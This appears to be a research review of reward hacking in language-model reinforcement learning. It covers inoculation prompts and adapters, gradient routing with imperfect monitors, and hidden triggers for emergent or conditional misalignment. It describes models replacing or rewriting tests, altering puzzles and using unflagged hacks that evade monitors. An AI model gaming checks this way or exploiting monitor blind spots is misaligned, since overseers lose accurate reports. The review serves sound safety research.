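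An earlier version of the experiment gave a much stronger result, but for a misleading reason. It used the hacking direction instead of a monitor to decide which answers to route. To save time, it also added about four ready-made hacks to each batch of roughly 32 answers for the first 30 steps. The deployed model's hack rate was zero, compared with 0.323 without routing.

A direction computed from text about vampires and werewolves, unrelated to programming, also gave a hack rate of zero. The added hacks came from a different source than the model's own answers, and no honest solutions from that source were added. The direction therefore only had to separate answers from the other source from the model's own, which is much easier than recognising a hack. A random direction gave a rate of 0.094, or about three hacks in 32 problems, but 32 problems are too few to reliably distinguish that rate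 from zero.

The advantage disappeared once the model wrote all the answers itself. No direction computed without labels scored above 0.5 at recognising hacks, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts false alarms more heavily than missed hacks. When applied to gradients, the vampire direction scored 0.37 and a direction from hand-written examples of hacking scored 0.19. Adding as many honest solutions as there were hacks, from the same source, would have removed the most obvious clue in the earlier version.

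## What happens if the misbehaviour is supplied ready-made during training?

Half of an adapter that started out aligned with hacking did not reliably learn the hack. Developers can go further and supply the complete misbehaviour before the always-active weights begin to learn. This is the limiting case of a difference in learning speed, because one component has finished before the other starts. They can do this with an adapter, a vector added to the model's internal values, or a single sentence in the prompt. Training with this addition in place and removing it at deployment is called inoculation.

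### How much is left to learn

Suppose a model chooses between hacking and solving a problem honestly, and hacks with probability p. A supervised example of the hack pushes up the score for hacking in proportion to 1 − p, as in a classifier. If p is 0.02, this factor is 0.98. If a supplied component has already raised p to 0.95, the factor is only 0.05, so the push is about 20 times weaker.

The push never reaches zero, and every hack in the data pushes the same way, so the always-active weights can still learn the hack if training lasts long enough. Suppose the supply adds a fixed amount to the score and each example moves the always-active weights' own contribution by 0.01 × (1 − p). The last column shows how many hack examples it then takes to raise the deployed model's hack rate, without the supply, from 2% to 50%.

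| Probability of the hack with the supply | Push from the first example | Hack examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (no supply) | 0.98 | about 490 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 5,200 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | about 92,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 480,000 |

At 0.95, the first push is 20 times weaker, but learning takes almost 190 times as long because everything the always-active weights learn makes the combined model more confident, which weakens the next push.

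The calculation assumes that the prompt or adapter supplying the misbehaviour keeps its full effect throughout training. In a real network, training also changes how the other weights respond to the prompt or adapter, so its effect could fade.

Honest examples in the same data have the opposite effect. Each one pushes the hack's score down by p, here 0.95. If half the examples are honest and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them, the always-active weights learn to offset the supply until the combined model hacks half the time. When the developer removes the supply, the learned offset remains, and the probability of hacking drops to about 0.1%, below the original 2%. The same effect may have kept the routed Qwen3-32B model from hacking at all.

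### Earlier forms of the idea

The idea comes from research on shortcuts in datasets. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer first train a model that can use only a known bias. For the pictures of cats and dogs, that model would receive only the brightness. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This is the same as adding the models' scores, so the bias-only model supplies the bias ready-made, and the main model learns mostly from examples that the bias-only model gets wrong. They use only the main model at test time.

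*Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses a related method against backdoors, behaviours that a hidden trigger in the input switches on. A small "honeypot" module, attached to the lower layers of a pretrained model, learns the backdoor so that the main network learns less of it. Unlike a ready-made module, the honeypot has to learn the trigger during training, from the same poisoned data as the main network, and has to do so early.

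In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) supplied the misbehaviour through a LoRA adapter, which they call a security vector, trained on 100 harmful questions and answers. They attached the frozen adapter to Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained the model's own weights on up to 1,000 other harmful examples. After training on 1,000 examples without the adapter, the model gave responses with the worst possible harmfulness score to 55% of harmful requests. When the adapter was attached during training and removed afterwards, the figure was 0%.

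The model could still learn other things. When the researchers added questions about 100 invented people to the harmful data, it learned to answer all of them correctly in the required format.

A frozen adapter might stop working as the weights around it change, so Zhou and colleagues prepared it by alternating several updates to the adapter with one update that trained the model's own weights on the harmful data. The adapter still gave less protection when they later trained the model at a learning rate of 0.005 instead of 0.001, but preparing a new adapter at the higher rate restored the protection. The test used only 20 harmful requests, but it supports the concern that a supplied misbehaviour can protect the model less when the other weights change a lot.

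### Supplying the behaviour with a sentence

If a model can already produce the behaviour on request, a prompt can replace the adapter. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions the same way. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that instruction, the new model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

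They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave much more broadly, for example by giving dangerous advice or expressing hostility to humans. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this broader misconduct on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, which the instruction did not describe.

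Whether a prompt works depends partly on its meaning. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt about subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one with no mention of errors did not. Tan and colleagues also created associations by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it, but "You are Alice" inoculated against capitals less well than an explicit instruction to use them. These results suggest that a prompt works through the behaviour it already evokes in the model.

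Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in *Inoculation Prompting* and tested it on a reward hack. They trained Qwen2-7B, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, on Python solutions that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later hacked less and solved more problems correctly than after ordinary training. With two of the four prompts they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than before training, although every solution in the data was a hack. The model could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those solutions.

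Three further experiments covered agreement with users' wrong answers in maths, reliance on an irrelevant cue in restaurant reviews, and rude replies in online debates. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. This fits the table above, since training pushes the model less to learn the behaviour when the prompt supplies more of it. Wording could still matter unpredictably. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

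The fifth case, Qwen2-7B, does not fit this explanation well. None of the prompts made it hack before training, yet they protected it during training. The model may have learned early in training to hack when the prompt asked for it, and this learned response may then have supplied the behaviour.

Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues also suggest that protection can weaken with more training steps. They suspect that training overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt. Protection could also weaken because each example still pushes the model slightly towards the misbehaviour, and these pushes add up.

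*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) extends the technique to the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its own models. Models that learned to hack in this training also became misaligned in more serious ways. Riché, Tan and colleagues report in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) that framing the hack as acceptable in the prompt reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, even when the models still learned to hack. In that case, the hack itself was still in the deployed weights. Reinforcement learning also complicates the technique, because a prompt that permits hacking can change which answers the model tries.

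### Vectors and frozen adapters

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, add the unwanted trait directly to the model's internal values, a method they call preventative steering. During training, the values h at a chosen layer become

h + αv

where α sets the strength. To find v, one compares the model's average internal values when it shows the trait with those when it does not. At deployment the developer leaves out αv. This avoids a fixed instruction in the training prompts, but a vector computed in this way is most reliable when the model already shows the trait under some prompts.

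Riché and colleagues use an adapter, which can also supply behaviour that no prompt can draw out of the model. The procedure has three stages:

1. They train an inoculation adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model and train a new task adapter on data that show both the unwanted trait and a wanted one.
3. They remove the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter.

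The inoculation adapter is thus a designated module that finishes learning before the always-active weights, here the task adapter, start. The frozen module in Ward and colleagues' comparison, which did less well than routing, also finished learning before the always-active weights started.

Two checks support the idea that the adapter works by supplying the trait. In most experiments, attaching it lowered the loss at the start of the second stage. When the researchers replaced it with a random adapter of the same overall size, the unwanted trait was about as strong as after ordinary training. An adapter that carried an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted one somewhat, but less than the right adapter did.

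A permanent supply has a disadvantage, because the task adapter always learns in its presence. The wanted trait can come to depend on the inoculation adapter and weaken when the developer removes it. Riché and colleagues therefore added gates that adjust the supply for each word. If the inoculation adapter normally contributes BAx to a layer with input x, the gated version contributes

B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

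The function σ turns each value into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the gate can weaken each component of the adapter separately. The gates start half open. They learn at 30 times the task adapter's rate because they should adjust to where the supply is useful before the task adapter has adapted to it.

Another variant uses complementary gates, which multiply the task adapter's output by 1 − g(x). Where a gate is 90% open, the task adapter contributes a tenth of its normal output, and its gradient shrinks by the same factor. This works partly like a learned gradient mask, but it also changes the output. The gates are removed at deployment, so the task adapter acts at full strength even where the gates had reduced its output during training.

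### Nine tests of inoculation adapters

The experiments cover five families of models and nine pairs of traits. Four of them measure emergent misalignment after training on harmful advice.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | stating confidence | poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | academic sources | misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | technical terms | misalignment from financial advice |
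| Qwen2.5-7B | French | capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | advertising | misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | capital letters | hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B (base model) | capital letters | excessive agreement with users |

In the last three cases, prompts fail to draw out the unwanted trait. The cipher is the clearest example. It shifts the first letter of every word forward by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, the third by 9 and so on, so the French word "oui" becomes "vcr". The model could not do this when instructed to, but an adapter could learn it from text unrelated to the later training data.

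The task data then consisted of 50,000 answers in enciphered French, none of them containing ordinary French words. When the cipher adapter was attached during this training and removed afterwards, the model answered in French but could not reliably use the cipher. An inoculation prompt did not prevent the model from learning the cipher. This is good evidence that a supplied component can separate two things that occur together in every example, even when one of them is a new ability. But the ability being suppressed was modest, since even ordinary training produced poor enciphered French, which scored slightly above 0.20 out of 1.

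Averaged over the nine experiments, the plain adapter suppressed unwanted traits most strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than prompts or steering did. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted traits as steering did and suppressed the unwanted ones more. Complementary gates kept about as much of the wanted traits as ordinary training did and suppressed the unwanted ones about as strongly as steering did. No other method in the comparison did better on both measures.

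The confidence intervals are too wide to establish how large the advantage is, and the ranking varied greatly between experiments. Riché and colleagues also chose three of the nine experiments because they expected prompts to do poorly, which favours the adapters in the average. But in the four misalignment experiments they favoured prompts and steering by reporting the best of three versions, while using the first adapter they trained.

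An adapter need not be trained on data similar to the task data. In six of the experiments, the researchers also trained an adapter on unwanted answers to the task data's own questions, and it did not suppress the trait significantly better than one trained on other questions. A developer might therefore reuse one adapter for several tasks, but would still need examples of reward hacking to train an adapter against it.

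### Has the model learned the behaviour only on cue?

A model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may still have learned to show the misbehaviour when something like the prompt is present.

A small extension of the earlier calculation makes this objection precise. Let c be 1 when the prompt is present and 0 when it is absent. The score for the unwanted behaviour is

starting score + general part + c × (initial effect of the prompt + added effect of the prompt)

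Training can raise the general part, which makes the model misbehave with or without the prompt, or the added effect, which makes it respond more strongly to the prompt. If every training example contains the prompt, c is always 1 and both receive the same gradient. The data then do not determine which one the model learns, just as the loss did not determine how two branches divide a hack. Testing without the prompt measures only the general part.

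A related prompt may also trigger part of the response. Suppose the score starts at −3.9 and the original prompt adds 8. A similar sentence with half that effect would raise the score to 0.1, and the model would misbehave slightly more than half the time. The always-active weights contain this conditional behaviour, so removing the prompt at deployment does not remove it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found many examples of this. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and then asked it general questions. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers from this model, but not from the original model or one trained on secure code.

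Dubiński and colleagues also tested a hidden persona. The training data contained 90 answers consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of cases when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of their answers when they received no system prompt. With the training prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100%.

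Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates. Results for some prompts varied greatly between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt narrowed the range of prompts that triggered the persona, so that range depends on the inoculation prompt's wording as well as on chance.

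If inoculation works by making the training data less surprising, a model should have less to learn from answers it wrote itself under the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the model still had something to learn. When the training prompt was restored, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under prompts that were similar or opposite to the training prompt.

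Further tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B support the same conclusion, because conditional misalignment was greater when the training answers were less probable for the model. But in the direct comparison, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not substantially reduce conditional misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced it but did not eliminate it.

The problem also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, with no inoculation prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the code data. A model can therefore use any regular feature of the training examples as a cue.

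For the same reason, inoculation prompts may succeed partly because the prompt changes between training and testing. In some experiments, a fixed prompt unrelated to the trait also suppresses it. Rephrasing an inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, so that no fixed wording can serve as a cue, often restores the wanted trait but also brings back some of the unwanted one. Placebo prompts failed in Tan and colleagues' work, so a change of prompt is not always enough. The prompt's content and the change of prompt probably both contribute, in proportions that vary between experiments.

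### Narrowing or removing the cue

One response is selective inoculation, which adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, every training answer was in capitals and half were also malicious. Adding the prompt only to the malicious half suppressed malice about as well as adding it everywhere, and the model kept more of its tendency to write in capitals. The advantage was negligible when the wanted trait was citing sources. Each condition had only one training run.

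Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, also vary the prompts on the safe examples, a method they call stratified inoculation. Of 5,000 training positions, 3,750 contain both traits and carry the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 repeat a pool of 250 safe examples under four kinds of prompt: neutral ones, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite trait and instructions to ignore the inoculation prompt. In the formula above, these examples push the score down in cases where c is zero or close to it, so the general part and the added effect no longer receive the same push.

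Across five pairs of traits, this reduced the unwanted trait, under prompts that did not ask for it, to the level seen in a model trained only on safe data. The improvement also held for kinds of prompt that the safe examples had not included. Using a single neutral prompt for the safe examples helped less, which supports the view that the cue had been too broad because the data lacked contrasts.

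The classifier used in stratified inoculation only has to identify some examples as safe with high confidence. Giving the inoculation prompt to safe examples by mistake did little harm, but treating unsafe examples as safe restored the unwanted trait, because the model then learned the trait under ordinary prompts. The researchers introduced these errors at random, so the result may not hold for a real monitor, whose errors are more systematic.

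By design, the exact inoculation prompt still triggers the unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this effect by pairing the prompt with some safe answers. They also tied the trait to a password, a single token that a developer could block at deployment. However, the password sometimes brought out part of the trait even under a neutral prompt. Both measures restrict access to the behaviour, but the always-active weights still contain it. So far, the tests cover only supervised training.

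When an adapter supplies the trait instead of a prompt, the cue is the adapter rather than a piece of text. The task adapter may still learn something that works only together with the inoculation adapter, but the developer removes the inoculation adapter, and users cannot restore it by typing a sentence. In three experiments where inoculation prompts had created unexpected triggers, Riché and colleagues found no new triggers with the plain adapter, a few weak ones with ordinary gates, and clearer ones with complementary gates, though these were still weaker than those from prompts.

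An automated auditor also searched for triggers in long conversations. The prompts it found did not make models trained with plain or ordinarily gated adapters significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues consider this weak evidence because a search can miss a rare trigger. Directly asking the deployed model for the trait also often works better after training with an inoculation adapter than after training on safe data alone, so some of what the adapter was meant to hold still ends up in the always-active weights.

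## What changes when the model generates its own training examples?

Most inoculation experiments use fixed training data. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples, so a component that makes a hack more likely also adds more hacks to the training data. A component that supplies a misbehaviour can therefore increase how much of it the always-active weights learn.

### A hack has to be sampled before training can reinforce it

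Suppose again that a model hacks with probability p, and that a score z controls p. When the model writes a hack, the slope of that answer's log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p. When it writes anything else, the slope is −p. Multiplying each slope by the answer's advantage A and averaging over what the model writes gives

expected push on z = p(1 − p) × (A_hack − A_other)

In on-policy training, the push towards a hack is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model writes the hack. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this as the basic law of such training. A supervised example pushes in proportion to 1 − p alone, because the hack is in the data whether or not the model would have written it.

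GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the hack earns more than every other answer and the others tie, this division removes the effect of the bonus's size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that in large groups the division also turns p(1 − p) into √(p(1 − p)), which helps rare hacks. Small groups help them less, because many contain no hack. A group of G answers provides no learning signal if all its rewards are equal, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

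| Probability of the hack | Push from a supervised example | Expected on-policy push, reward gap of 1 | The same with GRPO's division, groups of 16 | Groups of 16 with any contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | almost all |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 15% |

A component that raises the hack's probability from 0.1% to 50% halves the push from a supervised example. Under GRPO, it makes the expected push more than 100 times stronger. Supplying the hack this way therefore protects the other weights in on-policy training only if it brings that probability close to 1, or if something else keeps those weights from learning.

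The p in the formula belongs to whichever model writes the answers. In GRAFT, the routing algorithm of Ward and colleagues, the combined model writes the answers to the target task. If the designated module leads it to try an unflagged hack, that hack updates the always-active weights, even if those weights would almost never have produced it alone. The module can also reduce such updates by filling the batch with flagged hacks, which leaves less room for unflagged ones.

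### How well does the initial frequency predict a hack?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) used an artificial hack to test the role of initial frequency. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward whenever a story contained a particular word. Each run rewarded one word and lasted 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
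|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but does not prevent it. The company offers hosted training, and its post promotes free credits for such experiments. The post gives one figure per word and no measure of variation between runs. The percentages match counts out of 640 stories. If that was the sample size, the estimates for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" are based on one, two and three stories respectively.

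How quickly the hack took over also depended on the rest of the reward. With "silver" as the hidden word and a list of writing rules as the visible task, the hack took over after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule, which it almost never did. It took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit for seven rules, because the model could then improve gradually at the visible task, and that progress competed with the hack for the training signal.

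A much larger experiment shows that the initial frequency of hacking is a limited predictor of how soon a model will start hacking often. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved LeetCode problems that contained a loophole. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers hack. Some models that hacked more often before training had a later onset than others. For the same starting model, the onset also varied with the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems. Putting easy problems first tended to make the onset earlier, perhaps because the hard problems then came together at the end, when honest successes were scarce. Four orderings that the researchers chose with a simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four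 ordinary orderings.

Rare behaviours also don't always emerge. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a puzzle game in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. Before each run, they calculated how many groups of attempts would contain at least one successful switch. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 such groups, half did with about 35, and nine in ten did with about 80. These numbers are specific to their game, but the count predicted the outcome across many training settings.

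When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the pretraining data, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning instead cut the switch's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool usually worked and kept earning reward. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned the switch, so whether a behaviour is too rare to learn depends on the training budget. Rarity and limited training may also explain two runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the model did not discover an exploitable bias within the standard training time. The biases favoured a polite closing tone and a rigid format, both uncommon in those tasks.

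Larger groups, meaning more answers per problem, had opposite effects in the two experiments. Deng and colleagues saw hacking start earlier with larger groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of attempts fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups, and hacking became widespread less often as a result.

The most direct evidence that the initial frequency of hacks matters comes from experiments that vary it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) first trained models on 2,000 example solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and then applied reinforcement learning. All three models they tested began hacking earlier when the examples contained more hacks. In another experiment, about 1.2% of some 15,600 examples were hacks, yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in more than 96% of its answers. When they removed those hacks before the first stage,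 hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

### Why one hack can crowd out another

A monitor that recognises only some hacks makes it important which form the model comes to prefer. Suppose two hacks earn the same reward and so have the same advantage A. The expected push on the score of hack i is

p_i × (A − average advantage)

The bracket is the same for both hacks, but p_i is larger for the one the model samples more often, so that hack's lead grows. Rad and colleagues prove that, in their idealised model, the equally rewarded answer with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. The lead grows more slowly as failures disappear, because an answer has no advantage when all the others succeed too.

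In a small simulation in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), three answers were equally correct, but after 299 steps nearly all the probability had moved to one of them. The model then sampled the other two so rarely that they could not recover. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) offers a different account, in which GRPO favours no correct answer over another and random variation between batches eventually makes it settle on one. For a developer, relying on a monitor that recognises the most common hack should be fairly safe if an early lead decides the outcome, but if chance decides it, the model will sometimes settle on a hack that the monitor doesn't flag.

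Trained models tend to settle on one form of hack. Khalifa and colleagues let models edit both a puzzle and the test that checked it. When one model always chose its most probable words, all its hacks altered the test file. Another model's hacks all changed the puzzle's target number.

Neither theory fully covers reward hacking, because an honest solution often gets as much reward as a hack and is far more common at the start of training. But on problems the model cannot solve honestly, only hacks succeed, and what the model learns from them can spread to problems it could have solved honestly.

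### A monitor that recognises one hack in three

Ward and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle for their main reinforcement learning experiment with Qwen3-8B. One prompt gives the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98. The model must reach the target using each number exactly once, here by adding all three. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and earns full reward if its solution passes its own test. It can cheat in three ways:

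- replace the test with one that always passes
- delete the rule that it may use each number only once
- change the numbers or the target to make an easier puzzle.

The monitor flags every hack that replaces the test and no others. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on the example solutions from Khalifa and colleagues so that it would try hacks more consistently. The model then hacked in 4.7% of its answers. Replaced tests accounted for 2.0 percentage points, deleted rules for 1.6, changed puzzles for 0.8 and other hacks for 0.4 (these don't sum exactly to 4.7 because of rounding). The monitor's initial recall was therefore about 43%.

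The researchers ran GRAFT with eight random seeds and each alternative with three. They measured skill on versions of the puzzles that the model could not hack.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| No intervention | The model replaced the test in most answers. In two of three runs, training collapsed and skill fell far below its starting level. |
| Penalty for flagged answers | The model never replaced the test, but deleted the rule in about 26% of answers. |
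| Inoculation prompt | Hacking fell but did not disappear, and skill was lower than with GRAFT. |
| Preventative steering | Hacking fell but did not disappear, and skill was lower than with GRAFT. |
| Anchor problems only | The model did not learn to hack, but its skill improved only slightly. |
| Two branches without routing, one removed | Skill matched GRAFT's, but the model hacked in about 22% of answers. |
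| GRAFT, module removed | The model hacked in 1.6% of answers. |

With its module still attached, the GRAFT model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers. The two unflagged hacks did not become more common during training. GRAFT also improved the model's skill, though the size of the gain is unclear. Ward and colleagues report a gain of roughly 16 percentage points in their main text, but the solve rates in their appendix rise by 19 points, from 60.2% before training to 79.2% after.

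The comparison may be somewhat unfair to inoculation prompting. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, the penalty and preventative steering, but for inoculation prompting they reused the rate from the runs without intervention. That rate was three times GRAFT's and had led to collapse in two of those three runs.

In a second version, half of the prompts stated that the test was read-only, and the reward ignored any changes to it. All the methods then reached about the same skill, and inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on hacking too. The read-only prompts probably helped because the model could keep practising honest solutions on them even if it always hacked elsewhere. GRAFT's advantage over inoculation prompting thus depended on every prompt allowing hacking.

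The module learned to do more than replace one kind of test. On LeetCode problems with visible tests, the original model hacked 11.5% of the time, the combined model 39.6% and the deployed model 9.9%. The combined model mostly copied the expected answers into its code, which the number puzzles do not allow. But this transfer depended on the format. In four of five further versions whose prompts differed more from those in training, the combined model hacked about as often as the original.

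### Why a penalty favours the hacks it misses

A penalty lowers the reward only for hacks that the monitor flags. Four correct answers from object_qa might include two plain ones, one with "actually", which the monitor flags, and one with "indeed", which it misses. If flagged answers lose 2 points, the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, −0.9 and 1.1. The advantages are then +0.54 for each plain answer, −1.73 for "actually" and +0.66 for "indeed". Training removes the flagged hack first. After that, the rewards differ only by the bonus for "indeed", so the model learns to use that word.

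A developer who sees only the monitor's output would think the penalty had worked. Ward and colleagues chose the best number-puzzle model by high reward and few flagged hacks, both of which such a developer could measure. Among the alternatives to GRAFT, the best model by these criteria was trained with the penalty and actually hacked in 28% of its answers.

A monitor that detects every hack avoids this problem. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised every hack in their environment, hacking fell below 20% and the model's honest success rate kept improving. Hacking in this environment always requires changing a file, so a simple file comparison detects it.

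GRAFT leaves the rewards unchanged, so the combined model has no incentive to switch to hacks that an imperfect monitor fails to flag.

### Six small tasks

Ward and colleagues repeated the comparison on the six small tasks with SmolLM2-135M, each of which also contains prompts on which hacking earns nothing.

| Task | Hack | What the monitor misses | Initial rate of all hacks | Initial rate of missed hacks |
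|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | repeating it several times | copies with other words between them | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Add three-digit numbers | using intensifiers | answers without "indeed" | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Sort a list of numbers | copying the list unsorted | copies with added characters, such as commas | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Answer questions about objects (object_qa) | using intensifiers | answers with only "indeed" | 8.0% | 6.4% |
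| Name a city's country | using intensifiers | answers without "indeed" | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Answer a given persona | using flattering words | answers without "beautiful" | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Models still hacked when trained with a penalty or with flagged answers filtered out, almost always in ways the monitor missed. Models trained without intervention, or with two branches but no routing, produced both flagged and unflagged hacks. After its module was removed, the model trained with GRAFT hacked the least. It improved at the intended tasks on average, but was often worse at them than a model trained with a penalty.

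In these tasks, GRAFT's anchor updates also penalise flagged hacks. The researchers tested whether GRAFT depended on this penalty by running it without one, using unhackable prompts as anchors. The deployed model did not hack even when there were 16 ordinary answers for every anchor answer. But with the penalty method, hacking persisted in five of the six tasks even when half of the answers came from unhackable prompts. These runs are weaker evidence about skill, because training on the unhackable prompts alone often improved it.

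With less reliable monitors, which flagged only 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks they could normally detect, GRAFT still led to less hacking than a fixed penalty of 2 points, but often also to less skill. In object_qa, a rate of 10% means that the monitor catches only about 2% of the model's initial hacks.

These results do not show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in practice, because the researchers designed the tasks so that ordinary training would produce many flagged hacks and a penalty would fail to stop the unflagged ones. They did not adjust the split between flagged and unflagged hacks to suit GRAFT, but designing the tasks to produce many flagged hacks favours any method that relies on such hacks becoming common.

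### When the wrong hack wins

The addition task lacked that condition. Swapping what the monitor could and could not see left the deployed model hacking about 60% of the time. After the swap, the most common hack updated both branches, and training did not push the combined model to replace it with a flagged one.

GRAFT works in object_qa even though the unflagged hack is the most common one there too. This may be partly because ordinary training on object_qa makes the model often use both "indeed" and "actually", so the module still receives many flagged examples. Ward and colleagues similarly say that the swap did little harm in the city and persona tasks because flagged hacks remained a substantial share.

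A version of the sorting task failed for another reason. Normally, a prompt that allows no hack also tells the model to reply with only the sorted list. The researchers removed this instruction, so the only remaining clue was a subtle one, that the largest number came first. The model no longer distinguished the two kinds of prompt and copied the list every time, even where copying earned nothing extra.

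The formula at the start of this section applies to honest answers too. If the model never writes a sorted list, the probability of one is effectively zero, and training has nothing to reinforce. GRAFT can't change this, because it leaves the rewards as they are and the combined model keeps hacking. A penalty helps slightly, because it makes sorting worthwhile on more prompts. Removing the module removes the hack but can't add a skill that the always-active weights were never trained on.

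### Three explanations and what each can explain

Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why the always-active weights might learn little from unflagged hacks. In preempted exploration, the combined model already earns its reward from flagged hacks, so it tries fewer unflagged ones. The other two, inoculation and absorption, reduce what the always-active weights learn from each unflagged hack.

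| Result | Preempted exploration | Inoculation or absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged hacks stay rare in the number puzzles | can explain it | cannot explain why the combined model rarely tries them |
| Deployed model avoids unflagged hacks that the combined model keeps writing, in some small tasks | cannot explain it | could explain it |
| Qwen3-32B learns little hacking from fixed transcripts | cannot explain it, because the examples never change | could explain it |
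| Swapping the monitor in the addition task leads to hacking | fits, because the common hack is now unflagged | fits only if what the module learned from flagged hacks did not carry over |

Preempted exploration works best if the module makes flagged hacks much more likely without making unflagged ones more likely, whereas inoculation requires it to make unflagged hacks more likely too. Making unflagged hacks more likely is risky in on-policy training, because when a hack goes from rare to moderately common, the always-active weights train on many more examples of it, and each example still changes them considerably.

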